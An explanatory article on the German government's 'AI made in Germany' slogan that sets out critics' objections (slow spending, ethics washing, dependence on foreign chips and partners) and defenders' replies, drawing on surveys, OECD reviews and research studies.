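The three leading applications had each gained six or seven percentage points in a year. No company in the survey reported using models from Mistral, the leading European provider. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, responded that anyone who wants digital sovereignty must give European providers a chance. He saw an opening for them in smaller, specialised systems, which are enough for many tasks and cost less to run.

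These figures measure use, which can differ from preference. A company might want a German supplier and still choose ChatGPT because it performs better, or Copilot because its staff already use Microsoft's office software. The survey asked about a list of applications, and its results mainly cover chatbots, assistants and language models. They show little about AI inside machine tools or factory robots, where the government expects German suppliers to be strongest.

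The figures also don't show whether buyers have heard of "AI made in Germany". A buyer can prefer German software without knowing the slogan, or know it and think it stands for a test. The slogan did gain some recognition abroad as the name of a policy. Stanford University's AI Index for 2021, an annual report on AI, lists the whole German strategy as "AI Made in Germany".

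## What do critics say, and how do defenders reply?

Most critics of "AI made in Germany" argue that the government did too little to back up the slogan, that it used ethics as advertising, or that German AI depends too heavily on foreign technology to deserve the name. Few object to the wording itself. Some of the best-known criticism was about European policy and applies to the German slogan only indirectly.

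### Money and delivery

The day before the cabinet adopted the plan, the broadcaster DW quoted its goal of a globally recognised quality mark and asked whether the rhetoric matched reality. Michael Feindt, the founder of Blue Yonder, a German company that develops AI for retailers, thought €3 billion was a good start but "not very much". He said companies such as Microsoft or Google invested much more in AI in a single year, so people should not expect Germany to suddenly compete with the United States and China. He also saw cultural obstacles, because Germans worried about their privacy and valued hardware more than software.

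The comparison with Google is somewhat unfair, since the government expected others at least to match its money. A more serious complaint is that the government was slow to spend what it had promised. The German AI Association, which has almost 400 member companies, said the government had spent only €1.28 billion on the strategy by May 2023 (KI Bundesverband, 2023). That was about a quarter of the €5 billion planned since 2020, although more than 60% of the period from 2019 to 2025 had passed. The association blamed poor implementation rather than a lack of good strategy papers. It wanted flagship projects instead of money spread thinly over many small measures, and it criticised cuts to AI spending in the draft budget for 2024.

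The association did not object to the slogan and used it in the same statement. Its president at the time, Jörg Bienert, warned that the potential of AI "Made in Germany" would remain limited unless the government soon provided enough money for supercomputers.

Bitkom's *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen*, the industry association's 2025 recommendations to the new government, contains a later estimate. Citing the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, Bitkom expected spending to reach €3.5 billion, or 70% of the plan, by the end of that year. The two counts may cover different things, because to get from the earlier figure to this one, the government would have had to spend about €70 million a month from June 2023, three times its earlier average. Both associations represent companies that would benefit from more public money, and Bitkom asked for at least €10 billion over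 five years. Even so, both figures are far below what the government had announced.

Bitkom also complained that the strategy had too few measurable goals, which made it hard to correct course. The quality mark is a good example.

The three ministries responsible for the strategy commissioned an assessment from the OECD, which published it in 2024. The OECD found that ministries ran their AI projects under separate rules, without central coordination, and that the chancellery did not lead enough. It also found that companies were cautious about taking risks, and that some saw no need to innovate because business had gone well for so long. In the same year, the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the government, concluded that Germany and the EU were outside the world's leading group in AI and in danger of falling further behind (cited in Weber, Dachs and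 colleagues, 2026, *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa*, a study for the commission).

The OECD review also contains the best defence of the government's record. It describes German research as pioneering in all the important branches of AI and credits the country with computing capacity for researchers that most of Europe lacks. It lists the combination of excellent research and a human-centred approach among Germany's "unique" competitive advantages. Bitkom also saw clear progress in basic research and said the problem was the slow transfer of results into practice. The money therefore seems to have helped German science more than the products on which a label like "AI made in Germany" depends.

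The reviewers listed the introduction of an AI trust seal as a sign of Germany's active approach. They probably meant the promised MISSION KI label, which apparently never appeared. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason, since the initiative's entire budget of €32 million was less than 1% of the €5 billion.

### Ethics as a sales argument

In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the EU of "ethics washing", by analogy with companies that make themselves look greener than they are. He was criticising the EU's new ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, not the German slogan. He belonged to the 52-member expert group that had worked on the guidelines for nine months. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of.

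Metzinger argued that "trustworthy AI" is a conceptual mistake because only people can be trustworthy, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In his view, reliable AI would simply help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. He concluded that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, and that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

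Metzinger had evidence from the group's work. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) reports that the group's final text no longer contained the "red lines", the uses of AI that some members had considered non-negotiable. *No red lines*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making, explains that a company might want a debate about ethics because the longer it lasts, the longer it takes for laws to interfere with the company's business. Metzinger wanted universities to take the discussion "out of the hands of the industry", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

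His criticism of the word "trustworthy" is weaker against the German strategy. Its conditions for trusted AI were mostly technical properties, which an expert can examine in a machine without treating it as a moral being. The charge that ethics served as decoration fits the strategy better. Daly and colleagues described the "Artificial Intelligence Made in Germany" brand as central to the government's claims about human-centred, privacy-friendly AI, but noted that the government justified its spending almost exclusively by the need to keep up with international competitors. For them, the crucial question was whether anyone would put the ethics into practice.

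Defenders usually reply that a market advantage can pay for real safeguards. If customers prefer software that protects their data, a company earns back what it spends on protection, and its competitors have a reason to follow. Metzinger himself accepted much of this in *Geist aus der Flasche*, a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre. He called the basic European idea exactly right. He said Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, but ethically trustworthy products could become its unique selling point if buyers couldn't trust the alternatives. However, he doubted the sincerity of large European companies. In his experience, they wanted voluntary commitments, avoided legislation and threatened to leave Europe if politicians regulated them.

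He also conceded that industry had a good argument that high standards could drive investors and researchers to countries with lower ones. Business groups have argued this for years. The Federation of German Industries warned in 2018 that data protection must not become an obstacle to innovation. In 2023 the research network LAION, which publishes open datasets and models, argued in an open letter that the draft AI Act would hinder open-source development and make European companies more dependent on American providers.

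In *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the sociologists Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski found evidence on both sides. Some companies wanted clear rules, because common standards create an orderly market and prevent scandals that would damage AI's image. Others hoped to earn money from testing and certification, as the TÜV companies now do. But developers of recruitment software had gained a lead by selling early, even though their systems discriminated against some applicants. One expert told the researchers that AI companies naturally want to earn money and that ethics comes "from the outside". Buyers are therefore most likely to pay for safeguards that they can check or that the law requires, and the slogan gave them no way to check.

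Later events only partly confirmed Metzinger's fear that the debate would replace legislation. In June 2019 his expert group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the draft AI Act prohibited social scoring by governments. The EU later adopted the Act, despite the uncertainty over its timetable. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) describes the opposite risk, that critics of ethics washing now see AI ethics as trivialised, which may lead to "ethics bashing". The review defines ethics washing as misleading communication that gives an impression of ethical AI with no serious ethical work behind it. By that definition, the catalogues and tests that Fraunhofer and MISSION KI developed are not ethics washing, but advertising a product as ethical without using such tools could be.

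### The contrast with America and China

Advocates of European AI often argue that American companies care about profit, the Chinese state about control, and Europe about values. The German government hardly used this contrast in 2018, but the research ministry came close to doing so in 2023.

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski examined whether trustworthy AI is a German or European speciality. They analysed policy papers and other documents and conducted 19 interviews with 16 German AI experts between October 2021 and March 2022. Ten were scientists in basic or applied research, and six came from related disciplines and fields of application. The sample is small and from one country, and the interviews ended before ChatGPT appeared. However, their main argument about whether trustworthy AI is a speciality rests on the international documents, which readers can compare for themselves.

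More than 60 countries and territories had published over 700 AI policy documents since 2017, and many contained the same promises:

- Canada made the ethical implications of AI a main concern of its 2017 strategy, often called the world's first.
- India's 2018 strategy dealt with privacy and the prevention of bias.
- Australia's national research agency published an ethics framework in 2019.
- A Chinese white paper of 2021 named trustworthiness, traceability and fairness as key elements.

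Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it distorted reality to present ethical, trustworthy AI as a German and European invention. Daly and colleagues report that in 2017, the year before Germany's strategy, the British government announced that Britain would lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data and AI.

Official interest in the idea was also uneven within Germany. In its 2022 report, the EFI complained that the country was behind in AI. It discussed data protection and IT security but did not use the words "trustworthy" or "ethical" in connection with AI. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski took this as a sign that not everyone in innovation policy was persuaded that trustworthy AI was a competitive advantage. They concluded that a distinct German or European ethical framework was unrealistic.

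Defenders of the contrast can reply that similar documents do not guarantee similar practice. Daly and colleagues noted that China's principles lacked legal force, though they said the same of ethics guidelines elsewhere. Despite his criticism, Metzinger considered the EU guidelines the best in the world in 2019 and pointed to China's use of AI for mass surveillance. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski also accepted that the European approach "undoubtedly goes further" than those of the United States and China. European data protection law is stricter and carries tougher penalties, and the AI Act added binding rules.

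This is a good defence of European regulation but a weaker one of a German label, because the same rules apply in France and Spain. Germany's works councils are a better candidate for a national difference. They have more say than employee representatives in many other countries when an employer wants to use personal data, and the OECD credited Germany with actively involving employees in the introduction of AI. But these rights protect people who work in Germany, whatever software their employer buys, and do not extend to customers in other countries who buy German software.

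### Foreign chips and a Canadian partner

Now that the slogan is also associated with independence, it faces another objection, that German AI relies on foreign chips, models and capital. ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reports that two federal ministries signed a letter of intent with the American chip company Nvidia on 19 October 2026 to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants. Chancellor Merz was hosting about 200 business leaders at an investment summit in Berlin that day, according to deutschland.de's *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026).

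The partners reportedly planned to invest a nine-figure sum to bring Nvidia chips to Germany, with Siemens and Deutsche Telekom taking part. The announcement stressed the agreement's importance for German sovereignty. Before it came out, the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert comments, had asked researchers about such a partnership. According to *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), they considered it useful but no substitute for European hardware and software.

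Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, said doing without Nvidia was unrealistic at present. He welcomed the plan to let German companies adapt the models, run them themselves and keep control of their data, but he thought the sum was too small. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich called the agreement a necessary bridge. He argued that a country that refuses the best available chips for the sake of independence also loses the chance to develop its own AI systems. He thought it was decisive to keep control over the computers' operation, data and use while Europe looked for other suppliers and built up its own expertise.

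The same difficulty arises with the models and ownership of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. On 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public authorities and industry. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) used the phrase "Souveräne KI made in Germany" (sovereign AI made in Germany) in its headline. It also mentioned that Aleph Alpha had recently announced an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to build a transatlantic sovereign AI company.

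Kolibri is not entirely German geographically either, since Aleph Alpha trained it from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland, according to Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*. The model has 78 billion weights but uses only about 3.5 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computing it needs to run. LeMagIT's *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026) points out that Kolibri is not the best-performing reasoning model with public weights. Its advantages are its specialisation in German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency.

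Whether the Canadian partnership undermines the claim to sovereignty depends on whose independence is meant. Aleph Alpha published Kolibri's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, so German authorities can keep using the model whatever happens to the company, as they can with Soofi S. But they would still depend on Aleph Alpha and its partners for a better successor, and Germany has less control over where they develop it.

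Bitkom argues that a sovereign country needs first-rate abilities of its own in key technologies and a free choice among capable, trustworthy partners, but does not have to make everything itself. By this definition, agreements with Nvidia and Cohere are compatible with sovereignty as long as German users have alternatives. It is doubtful that they currently have alternatives for AI chips, since the large American AI companies and many Chinese ones use Nvidia's products too.

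Most defenders would rather Germany compete in specialised and industrial AI than try to match the largest American models. Glauner saw Germany's best opportunities in industrial AI, robotics, automation and chips that run AI inside a device. German companies have valuable factory data, which some have collected for decades, and high standards of quality, reliability and safety. Bitkom likewise recommended building industry-specific knowledge into AI applications. A machine manufacturer could then sell a product whose value comes largely from German engineering, even if it runs on an American chip. The older "Made in Germany" label works similarly, since a German car can contain many foreign parts.

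There are two reasons for caution. First, the agreement with Nvidia covers robots and industrial plants, so Germany is inviting a foreign supplier into the field where the researchers think Germany's chances are best. Second, the OECD found in 2024 that German manufacturing was adopting AI more slowly than other industries and that companies made too little use of industrial data. German suppliers can sell abroad, but without demanding customers at home they would find it harder to develop and prove their products.
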